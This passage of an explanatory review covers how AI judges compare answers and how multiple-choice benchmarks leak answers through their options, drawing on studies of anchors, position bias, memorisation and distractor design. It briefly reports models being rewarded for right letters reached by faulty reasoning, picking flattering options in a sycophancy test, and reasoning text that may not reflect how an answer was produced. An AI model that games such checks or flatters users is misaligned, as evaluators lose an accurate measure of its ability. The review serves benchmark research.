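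Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare two answers directly, using 7,000 pairs that it had also scored separately. The share of ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's separate scores were equal but the reference scores were not. When GPT-5 saw these answers side by side, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5 percent of those choices were right, so it could detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

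The gain from pairwise judging in single pairs did not carry over to a smaller test of choosing among four answers. The judge compared all six possible pairs, and the answer with the best record was selected. Recovery was lower than with pointwise scores for both GPT-4.1 mini (12.3 against 26.2 percent) and GPT-5 (68.6 against 79.8 percent). However, the test covered only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1 mini and 40 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery was so far above the 21.0 percent in the main study that the two sets of prompts are hardly comparable.

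### When sensitivity helps and when it harms

Landesberg's results and those of Tripathi and colleagues are compatible, because a judge that responds to small differences will respond to irrelevant ones too. Suppose two answers deserve 5.2 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and the judge gives only whole points. Both score 5, and a random tie-break picks the better one half the time. A judge that compares them directly may notice the difference and pick the better one every time.

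Now suppose an assertive tone makes the weaker answer seem 0.4 points better, raising it from 4.9 to 5.3. In a direct comparison, the judge prefers it to the stronger answer at 5.2, which is the wrong choice. The rounded pointwise scores are still 5 and 5. The same tone could change a pointwise score only if it moved an answer across a rounding boundary, for example from 5.4 to 5.8.

Pointwise scoring is therefore robust partly because it is insensitive to small differences of any kind. That isn't the whole explanation, since the pointwise judges of Tripathi and colleagues did notice broken formatting rules. The matched answers in that study didn't differ in formatting, so judges could only separate them by style. Landesberg's candidates came from closely related models and probably differed less in style than an answer and its deliberate rewrite would, which left differences in quality for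 the comparison to pick up.

A forced choice between two about equally good answers can also suggest a preference that the judge barely has. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each model compared every pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. In the comparisons, the judges usually named a winner, but an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict on the pair. These reversals were concentrated in certain tasks, with a median rate of 4 to 6 percent but rates above 20 percent in more than a quarter of the tasks. Since the order of the answers varied at random between runs, some of the reversals probably reflect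 position rather than chance.

In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts had, on average, a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of all 50. Repeating the judgment in this way does not reduce a bias towards assertive answers. To find out whether a format's sensitivity is useful for a particular task, a developer can restyle some answers without changing their content and count how many verdicts change.

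### The choice of opponent

Pairwise judging requires many verdicts when there are many models. Comparing 22 models, for example, means judging 231 pairs on every prompt. Many leaderboards instead compare each model with a single fixed one, the anchor, and rank the models by how often they beat it. The choice of anchor therefore determines one of the two answers in every candidate set.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the anchor, the model that all the others are compared with, on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark. They checked each resulting ranking against one based on all 231 pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the middling Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, only 5 pairs came out in a different order. When the anchor was o3, the strongest model, 21 pairs did, and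 weak models also made poor anchors.

The choice of anchor mattered more when the researchers used Arena's human-voter ranking as the standard. With o3 as the anchor, the judge ordered 66 percent of pairs the same way the voters did, compared with 79 percent for the best anchor, Qwen3 32B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that changing the anchor affected the results about as much as changing the judge.

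Strong anchors do badly because most of their comparisons have the same outcome. If a share q of the models beats the anchor on some prompt, and there are no ties, then the chance that the prompt separates two randomly chosen models is about

2q(1 − q).

The chance that one of two randomly chosen models beats the anchor and the other does not is at most one half, when half of the models beat the anchor, and falls to 18 percent when only a tenth do. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. The judges could mark a win as slight or clear, which separated some additional pairs. Even so, a prompt distinguished two models only 45 percent of the time with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61 percent with o3-mini, the best anchor on this measure.

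These rates determine how large a benchmark has to be. If one model wins 55 percent of the prompts that separate it from another, a researcher needs about 617 such prompts to show reliably that it is better. With o3 as the anchor, that means a benchmark of about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice the size of this one.

### Verdicts that go in circles

Ranking models by their results against an anchor also relies on verdicts being transitive: if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A should beat B. A single set of pointwise scores is always transitive because numbers are ordered, but pairwise verdicts may not be.

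Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted circular verdicts in groups of three answers from different models. GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts on 4 percent of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5 percent when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave them on 21 to 23 percent of prompts in every case. That is not far from the 25 percent expected if a judge decided each of the three comparisons by tossing a coin, since two of the eight possible results are circular.

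Both judges are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Tripathi and colleagues found similar rates for two Llama 3 models, 7.6 percent for the larger and 10.8 percent for the smaller.

Averaging over many prompts, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no three models that beat one another in a circle. But the size of each model's lead varied with its opponent enough to alter the ranking, so using Llama 3 70B as the fixed opponent produced a different order from using Claude 3 Opus. Matching every model with every other and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the results gave a ranking slightly closer to that of human voters, raising the rank correlation from 95.0 to 96.4 percent.

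They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons, in which a new model meets opponents close to its current estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model needs about five opponents. Choosing close opponents fits the finding about anchors, since a close match gives more information than a predictable one.

### From pairs to larger pools

In best-of-n selection, the best answer has to beat every other candidate. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, studied this with research agents, AI systems that search for information over many steps and then write a report. The researchers edited one step or passage in records of the agents' work to introduce a single flaw, such as a cited source that does not support the claim. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the flawed version.

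Even in single pairs, the best judges succeeded on only 46 percent of flaws in reasoning, 55 percent of flaws in tool use, and 48 percent of flaws in the report. Equal scores counted as failures, so these rates can fall below the 50 percent that guessing would give when a judge must pick one version. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 pairs with flawed reasoning, most likely because it gave both versions the same score. Judges were most accurate when they compared the two versions directly and reasoned before deciding, but these settings were expensive to run.

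Accuracy fell further when the judge had to find the original among four to seven flawed versions. It fell most for the long records of the agents' steps and less for the finished reports. Part of any such drop occurs because the judge must rank the original above every flawed version, not just one. If it ranks the original above any one flawed version with probability 0.9, and the comparisons are independent, it ranks the original above all five flawed versions in a set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In practice the comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same score for the original, so the probability would lie between 0.59 and 0.9. A judge's accuracy on pairs therefore overstates how often it will find the best of several answers, even if it judges each answer just as well.

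An easy wrong option, by contrast, makes the judge look better. Landesberg's data included a deliberately bad answer to every prompt, but the main analysis left these answers out. Including them raised recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the four good answers. A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of good and terrible answers will overestimate how well it can choose between good ones.

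### How many of the candidates are right

The share of correct answers in the pool also matters. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered thousands of difficult exam questions many times each, then ranked pools of its own answers and the arguments for them. On the questions it had most rarely answered correctly, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Its rankings improved steeply as correct answers became more common among its attempts.

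The pattern remained when the researchers gave the judge pools with exactly two correct and six wrong answers, so the main cause cannot be that correct answers are easier to spot when the judge sees more of them. More likely, questions that a model usually gets wrong also lead it to write convincing arguments for the wrong answer. The result was similar when a different model, Mimo v2.5, ranked DeepSeek's answers.

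The alternative to a judge is a majority vote, which selects the most common answer in the pool. The table compares the two methods on pools of eight answers, leaving out questions that the model always or never answered correctly.

| Correct answers among all attempts | Accuracy of the judge's first choice, compared with voting |
|---|---|
| Under 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
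| Over 62.5% | −3.2 points |

The judge beats voting even where its rankings are poor, because voting almost never finds the right answer when most of the candidates are wrong. When most are right, voting is reliable, and the judge sometimes picks a wrong answer over the correct one that won the vote. Across all pools, voting was right 63.8 percent of the time and the judge's first choice 69.0 percent. Voting that gave more weight to candidates the judge ranked highly was right 70.9 percent of the time.

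Pool size had a similar effect. The judge's first choice beat voting by 13.5 points with two candidates, but this advantage had disappeared by 16 candidates. The experiment probably favoured the judge because the prompts asked the model to consider a different exam option on each attempt, which may have produced more wrong answers, and more varied ones, than ordinary sampling would. Voting will be harder to beat when a model's attempts are more often correct.

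### Order effects in current judges

Early model judges often changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* used 439 questions and 15 judges to measure how far this is still true. Eight of the judges were typed decision models such as Jev, which return probabilities and no text.

| Judges | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers, per 100, beyond chance |
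|---|---|
| Two language models from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 37 and 21 |
| Five language models from 2026 | At most 6 |
| Eight typed decision models from 2026 | About 8 to 24 |

The order of the answers therefore now has almost no effect on the newest language-model judges, but it still affects the decision models that might replace them. They are attractive because a typical decision model costs about a thirty-seventh as much per verdict as a 2026 language model. All the prompts told the judge to ignore the order, so that instruction alone does not prevent the effect.

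The study's results do not show why the decision models are more affected. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are based on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed little position bias as a language-model judge. The difference could come from their further training, the form of the request, or the lack of an explanation before the verdict.

The judges' probabilities partly predict which verdicts will flip. Across most of the irrelevant cues in the study, 30 percent of verdicts with a probability under 0.6 flipped, compared with 3 percent of those over 0.9. This fits the worked example above, where a small irrelevant advantage mattered because the answers were close.

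Pointwise scoring can have order effects even though the judge sees only one answer. The scoring guide often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and this list is itself a set of options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged such lists so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position bias would choose each of the five positions 20 percent of the time. When scoring summaries of news articles, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost equally often.

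On prompts with several candidate answers, the order of the scores in the guide changed the top-ranked answer 15 to 41 percent of the time. Averaging over different random orders reduces the problem for some judges, and three orders gave those judges about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. Averaging improved agreement with human raters mainly for the judges with a strong bias.

### What swapping the order repairs

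The usual remedy in pairwise judging is to ask twice, with the answers in both orders, and to average the results. Suppose the judge's log-odds for answer A over answer B are q when position plays no part, and that coming first adds b. The judge then gives

- A first: q + b
- A second: q − b

Averaging over both orders gives q, which removes the position bias. If the judge returns only a verdict and always picks the first answer, each answer wins once and the result is a tie. With the typed decision models, averaging doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

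Judging a pair in both orders and averaging the results doesn't remove a bias that belongs to the answer itself. Suppose A's log-odds of winning are q without bias, its assertive tone adds s, and its position adds or subtracts b. The two orders give q + s + b and q + s − b, and their average still contains s. The pairwise judges of Tripathi and colleagues saw every pair in both orders, and about 35 percent of their preferences still flipped. The circular verdicts that Xu, Ruis and colleagues counted also remained after averaging. Swapping also can't correct for a badly chosen anchor or a pool without a good answer.

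The remaining biases can be much larger than order bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent when the better of two answers was rewritten in an emotional tone. Some of that drop may be justified, because the better answers in these pairs were better for their clarity, and the rewriting may have made them less clear.

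The researchers also added invented citations, which tended to make the decision models less likely to choose an answer. Typical accuracy fell from 66 to 41 percent when the citation was on the better answer, and rose to 81 percent when it was on the worse one. A test that puts these citations only on the worse answers would therefore make this bias look like good judgment.

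## Audits of existing tests: what the written options give away

A published test can also reward a bias by accident if its right answers share a trait that the wrong ones lack. Researchers audit tests for such traits by keeping the options as written and measuring how often a model picks the right answers without seeing the questions.

### Hiding the question

In a choices-only audit, the researcher deletes the question, lists the options and asks a model which one is right. A model that gets no information from the options should do no better than random guessing, so if it scores higher, it must be using information other than the question.

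The result depends on how thoroughly the researcher looks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find right answers from the options alone, then measured its accuracy on questions it had not been trained on. If a test had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half the test and measured it on the other half. The last column shows the model's gain over chance as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

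| Test | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU consists of questions in 57 subjects, many of them from real exams for students and doctors. It did best of the tests audited, but even its options contain some clues to the correct answers. MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, yet the model scored 51 percent without seeing the questions or the images.

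The same model answered 23 percent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly when the researchers asked it to guess without training, and 41 percent after training. The 41 percent is a lower bound, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed.

### Two repairs

The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. In 2025 Chizhov and colleagues found that models could score up to 70 percent by guessing from the options, so they published a corrected subset called GoldenSwag. Untrained models guess less accurately on GoldenSwag, but a model trained by Chandak and colleagues scored 6 points higher on it than on the original. The correction reduced the clues that untrained models use and left others that a model can learn.

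TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, originally had four options per question. Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that looking for the odd one out was often enough to answer it. The test's creators then released a second version with one right and one wrong answer, since neither of two options can be the odd one out. This doubled the score expected from random guessing, from 25 to 50 percent. A trained model still found the right answer 83 percent of the time. That score isn't directly comparable with one on four options, but the new version clearly still contained other clues.

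### How option writers leave clues

Some right answers stand out by their length or format. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of plant and animal cells are missing from bacteria. Nine options list three components each, and the right one lists six. Another question asks for a change in entropy. Nine options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the right answer is 0 with no unit. Writers may take more care over the right answer, or they may copy it from a source that formats it differently.

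The odd one out can also differ in content. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question. The model chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct, as the question was which item could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

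Making the wrong options resemble the right one can create the opposite clue, the convergence that NCCPA warns about. If the right answer is "a cold, dry wind", a writer who changes one detail at a time might get "a warm, dry wind", "a cold, wet wind" and "a cold, dry current". Three of the four options are then cold, three are dry and three are winds, but only the right answer is all three.

Repeating an option can also hint at the answer. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger listed "an electron" twice, alongside a proton and a neutron, a model's written reasoning cited the repetition as a sign that the electron was the intended answer.

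### Memorised questions

Models can also do well on a choices-only audit because they have seen the test before. Developers collect training text from the internet, where many tests are posted, so a model might recognise a set of options and recall which one was correct. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Question Really Matter?* that this is the main cause. They audited 17 open models on six tests and found, for example, that Qwen2-72B answered 48.8 percent of MMLU questions correctly from the options alone.

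Shuffling the options barely changed the results, which rules out a preference for certain positions. Cao and colleagues then kept each right answer but replaced the wrong ones with wrong answers to other questions, using the same subject if the test was divided into subjects. Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell to 35.3 percent. They take this as a sign that models remember particular combinations of options. But the replacement would also destroy an odd-one-out clue and make the hidden question harder to guess, so the fall doesn't favour memory over the other explanations.

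In a more informative experiment, they trained models on the questions from 15 subjects of a test and measured choices-only accuracy on those subjects and on 15 others. CMMLU is a Chinese test similar to MMLU.

| Model and test | Subjects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | In the training data | 30.8% | 63.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Not in the training data | 27.7% | 36.5% |
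| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | In the training data | 33.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | Not in the training data | 32.0% | 34.4% |

Memorisation can therefore produce very high choices-only accuracy, but this doesn't prove that it did so in the 17 audited models, whose training data are mostly secret. The model also gained 8.8 points on the other MMLU subjects, whose questions it had not trained on, probably because it had learned clues that recur across subjects. Its score there, 36.5 percent, is close to the 39 percent that Chandak and colleagues got on MMLU questions outside their training data. Such clues may let a small model score in the high thirties on MMLU, but a score near 50 percent probably requires memorisation, better guesses about the missing question, or clues that only a larger model can use.

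Cao and colleagues also built a detector for memorised questions. It shuffles the options four times and flags a question if the model, shown only the options, picks the right answer at least twice. In a test on 10,000 questions, half of which the model had trained on, it caught 85 percent of the memorised ones, and 76 percent of its flags were correct. But all the memorised questions came from HellaSwag and all the others from MMLU. HellaSwag's options are much easier to tell apart, so the detector may partly have detected the difference between the two benchmarks. A model that guessed at random each time would also be flagged on 26 percent of four-option questions.

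Exams that have never been public provide better evidence that the options contain clues, because memorisation can't explain the results. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, used private university exams in biopsychology and immunopharmacology, along with SciQ, a public set of science questions written by crowdworkers. Their software chooses an answer without asking a language model for one. It searches Wikipedia for the five passages most similar to the combined options, matches each passage to the option it most resembles, and picks the option with the most passages.

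This rule beat chance by 0.9 to 5.9 percentage points on the private exams and by 9.0 points on SciQ. Right answers thus tend to be about things that Wikipedia covers more fully than the subjects of the wrong answers. The question writers presumably introduced this difference without noticing, whereas PopMCQ built it in on purpose. Being common in Wikipedia is different from being well known to people. When 106 volunteers guessed which option most people would recognise, they did not favour the options that were common in Wikipedia, and in some sets they tended to choose the less common ones.

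### Guessing the hidden question

A model may also work out the question from the options. Given "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", a model in the study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger inferred that the question probably asked for a renewable resource, and chose trees. This takes some knowledge of the subject, so it is much less worrying than choosing the longest option, but the model still earns the point without reading the question.

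The researchers ran 12 models on three tests, with and without the question. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent from the options alone on ARC, a set of school science questions, most of which have four options. The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 written explanations from three models. Some explanations relied on shallow cues. For example, a model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the missing question. On ARC, explanations that used shallow cues were less likely to end in a right answer.

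On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83 percent of the time when the model then chose the correct answer, and 9 percent when it chose wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. This fits the idea that models succeed by reconstructing the question, but a model could also pick the right option for some other reason and then make up a question to suit it. That question would still match the real one more often than a question made up to suit a wrong option. The models' explanations passed several checks, such as mentioning clues that the researchers had planted, but a model's written reasoning can still differ from the process that produced its answer.

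*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an audit rule. A question has a shortcut if models find the right answer from the options alone but guess the question incorrectly. By this rule, 21 percent of the questions in Social IQa, a crowdsourced test about social situations, have shortcuts. But the rule also counts lucky guesses. Social IQa has three options per question, so a model that picked at random and never guessed the question correctly would appear to find shortcuts in a third of the questions. The rule is better suited to choosing questions for a person to inspect than to estimating how many are flawed.

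Editing the options gives clearer evidence about a single question. The car engine and the gas stove are both right answers, so the model probably stopped choosing correctly after the swap because the right answer was no longer the only non-kitchen item. Memory of the original options could have had the same effect, but the model described looking for the outlier both times. It picked the engine as the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen and, after the swap, the bottle as the only one that doesn't apply or preserve heat.

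### People and models as option writers

*BenchMarker* also compares 12 tests by origin and finds more flaws in those written by crowdworkers or models than in exams written by educators. Every HellaSwag question it checked broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions. But the tests also differ in subject and difficulty, and the language model that applied the rules agreed with human annotators only 81 percent of the time.

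For a cleaner comparison, Zotos and colleagues kept each question and its right answer but had five language models write new distractors. The table shows how many percentage points above or below chance the Wikipedia rule scored.

| Writer of the distractors | Biopsychology, 3 options | Biopsychology, 4 options | Immunopharmacology | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.9 | +5.9 | +2.4 | +9.0 |
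| Qwen3 8B | +4.0 | +5.9 | +11.2 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | +2.1 | +0.2 | +3.8 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3 80B | +8.7 | +13.5 | −0.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −5.6 |

Distractors from the Qwen models often gave away more about the right answer than human-written ones, while those from the other two models mostly gave away less. A negative number, meaning a result below chance, can also be a weak clue. With GPT-OSS-120B's distractors, the right answer to a SciQ question was the most common option only 19.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A test-taker who ruled that option out and guessed among the other three would be right about 27 percent of the time.

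The models' distractors resembled one another more than they resembled human-written ones. This held across model families, though the Qwen models were the most alike. An examiner who switches models may therefore get less new material than one who asks a second person. Zotos and colleagues used a short, plain prompt, so more careful instructions might produce more variety.

When a test mixes human and machine writing, shared habits can reveal which options a machine wrote. In a typical MMLU-Pro question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote six of the ten options. A classifier that could recognise all six would only have to choose among the other four. If it then did as well as on MMLU, it would score about 39 percent. The actual score was 41 percent. The match may be a coincidence, since MMLU-Pro also contains questions from other sources, but it shows how six extra options could fail to make guessing harder.

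A test with such flaws may still rank models sensibly. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built tests automatically from existing questions and answers, using a language model to write the distractors. It compared how these tests and expert-made tests ranked ten models on 11 topics in chemistry and healthcare. The rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. The lower correlations are too weak for choosing between similar models.

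### Distractors as training data

Clues matter more when developers train models on the questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a question many times and software rewards it whenever the final answer is correct. Multiple-choice questions are convenient for this because the software only has to compare letters, but this means that a model is also rewarded when it reasons badly and picks the right letter.

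Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability of a right answer after faulty reasoning as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the chance that the model favours the right answer for other reasons, such as eliminating absurd distractors. With λ = 0.5, s = 0.6 and four options, the probability is 0.3 + 0.125, or 42.5 percent. Using ten options lowers it only to 35 percent, while keeping four options but writing distractors that reduce s to 0.2 lowers it to 22.5 percent.

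To test the effect of weak distractors, Guo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro questions down to two options for training. The one distractor they kept was either random, the one that fooled a model most often, or the one that fooled it least often. They then tested the trained models on questions with ten options.

| Distractor kept for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Least tempting | 49.4% | 39.9% |
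| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Most tempting | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Most of the difference comes from the harm done by weak distractors, since the most tempting distractors barely beat random ones. With the weakest distractors, the models also wrote shorter reasoning and soon answered many training questions correctly on every attempt. Training on all ten options gave 58.6 and 50.1 percent, so the number of options also mattered. Part of that gain probably came from practice with the final test's format, because the models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options.

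### Writing and checking distractors

Guo and colleagues then developed a procedure for improving distractors and applied it to MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. In each round, a language model proposes a new distractor, and a check rejects any proposal that means the same as the right answer. The model that will later be trained answers the question several times, and a distractor's strength is the share of wrong picks that go to it. The new distractor replaces the weakest existing one if it is stronger. The researchers ran seven rounds.

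In a sample of 5,000 questions, the check caught 652 proposed distractors that were really right answers, such as "thiamine" where the answer was "vitamin B1". They affected 222 questions, or 4.4 percent. The check is essential because a right answer under another name will look like an excellent distractor, since a capable model will often choose it and the procedure will count each choice as a mistake. A check for synonyms may still miss a different answer that is also defensible. *BenchMarker* found some correct distractors and some implausible ones in MMLU-Pro, even though a second model and human experts had checked them.

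The new distractors reduced the share of responses that earned a reward despite faulty reasoning from 26 to 11 percent, in a sample of 200 that a model judged and people verified. Training on them instead of the original options raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 40.9 to 42.6 percent for Qwen2 7B and from 49.5 to 51.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues also found that models could write useful distractors for their own training, and that stronger models did not reliably write better ones; a distractor that misleads one model may not mislead another.

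In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) propose a check for existing tests. They replace all the distractors with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still get the question wrong, a person inspects it for ambiguous wording or an error in the answer key. The check can find problems with the keyed answer, but it doesn't measure the quality of the original distractors.

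### Whether models use the clues

A model that can find the answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has it. InternLM2.5-7B, for example, scored 74.9 percent on HellaSwag without the questions and 89.2 percent with them. It therefore answered at least 14.3 percent of the questions correctly only when it had them. For the rest, the two scores are consistent with the model always relying on the options or always using the question.

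Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, tried to measure the influence of the options while the question was visible. They took the model's two highest-scoring options and calculated the winner's lead over the runner-up with and without the question. They counted a choice as driven by the options if more than half of that lead was present without the question. About 20 to 40 percent of choices met this criterion when the prompt listed the options, and 50 to 60 percent did when the model only scored each answer as a continuation of the question.

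The models may still have used the question in those cases. Suppose the chosen option leads by 0.6 nats without the question and by 1.0 with it. The method classifies the choice as driven by the options, but the question added 0.4 nats to the lead and might have been enough by itself. The lead without the question may also come from a sensible guess about what the question was.

The entropy question shows that a model can overlook even an obvious clue. Chandak and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the full question and all ten options, including the bare 0. The model calculated 2.88 J/K and wrongly chose 3.2 J/K as the closest option.

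## Open against closed formats, and sets with no right answer

Answer options can lead a model to a correct answer it wouldn't have given without them, but they can also draw it away from one it would have given. Researchers measure the net effect by asking the same questions with and without options, as pollsters do with open and closed survey questions. They can also remove the correct option and check whether the model reports that none of the remaining options is right.

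### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared open and closed formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In the open format, a model reasoned in writing and gave its own answer. In the closed format, it saw the options before reasoning. In a third, two-stage format, the model reasoned about the question without seeing the options, then saw them and had to name a letter immediately. If models gain from the closed format mainly by reasoning about the options, most of that gain should disappear in the two-stage format.

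Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they were given no options. When models could reason only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their open-format performance.

Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. To allow for them, Raman and colleagues credited each model with random guesses on the questions it had failed in the open format. A model that scores 60 percent without options would be expected to score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 70 percent, on four-option questions. If it scores 90 percent, guessing doesn't account for the other 20 points. Nearly every model still did better with options after this correction. Another possible explanation, that models pick the option closest to a wrong result of their own, accounted for about 23 percent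 of the cases in which a reasoning model was right only with options.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, generally gained more from seeing options than other models did. The three reasoning models with the largest gains had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90 percent with options, so the larger ones differed from the smaller ones mainly in scoring higher without options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77 percent without options, so it could gain at most 23 points.

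The two-stage format works less well for reasoning models, because most of them can't name a letter without reasoning again. The Qwen3 models are an exception, since users can switch their reasoning off. These models gained more from reasoning about the question and options together than any non-reasoning model did, even after the researchers subtracted what the models could get from the options alone.

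The grading may also have widened the gap. The software that compared open answers with the correct ones could have rejected right answers in an unexpected form. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) was more lenient, accepting computed answers within 20 percent of the correct value. After the researchers corrected for chance and removed questions with faulty answer keys, models still scored 12 to 27 points higher when given answer options. For the weakest models, part of this gap may reflect difficulties with the computing procedure.

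### When the gap is small or reversed

The gap varies by model and subject. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that providing answer options on news questions raised accuracy by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for the weaker GPT-4o mini, averaged over regions. For GPT-5, the gap on Arabic news was 32 points.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models' answers to matched questions, 220 in all, in open and closed formats. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were 9.2 points higher when the models were given answer options. But on questions testing whether a model would tell users what they wanted to hear, the models did better in the open format, by 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Claude Opus. Perhaps the models chose flattering answers from the list that they would not have written themselves. The grading also differed, since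 software marked the closed answers and a language model marked the open ones.

An average gap can hide errors in both directions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five commercial models questions about long recordings in both formats. Leaving aside the 39 percent of open answers that were partly right, the results were:

| | Right in the open format | Wrong in the open format |
|---|---|---|
| Right in multiple choice | 21% | 19% |
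| Wrong in multiple choice | 6% | 15% |

For almost half of the correct picks in this table, the model's open answer was wrong. In one of the opposite cases, all five models summarized a recording correctly when they had no options, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when given a list.

A multiple-choice score can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, sometimes because of how the options are laid out. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) asked models how urgently patients needed care. A small Gemma model was right 71.7 percent of the time in free text but only 55.0 percent when it chose among four lettered options, mostly because it picked B when the answer was C. Shuffling which answer went with which letter raised its multiple-choice score to 69.8 percent.

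Researchers also use the wrong options a model picks to diagnose what it has misunderstood, as teachers do with students. The later conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* warns against this, because those options often misrepresent the mistakes the model made.

### Answer matching

Most tests use options because they make grading easy. Chandak and colleagues, whose audits found so many clues in the options, propose a way to grade open answers automatically. They call it answer matching, and it has three steps:

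1. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, usually the right option from the original test.
3. The matcher decides whether the two answers agree. It does not decide whether the answer is correct.

The answer must contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog" but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1 percent.

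To compare grading methods, the researchers used Scott's π, which measures how often two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each mark 70 percent of answers as correct. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, by chance. If they agree on 90 percent, π is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.76. π ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

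The first test used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to competition mathematics problems, which rule-based software can grade reliably. The table shows how well other grading methods agreed with the software.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
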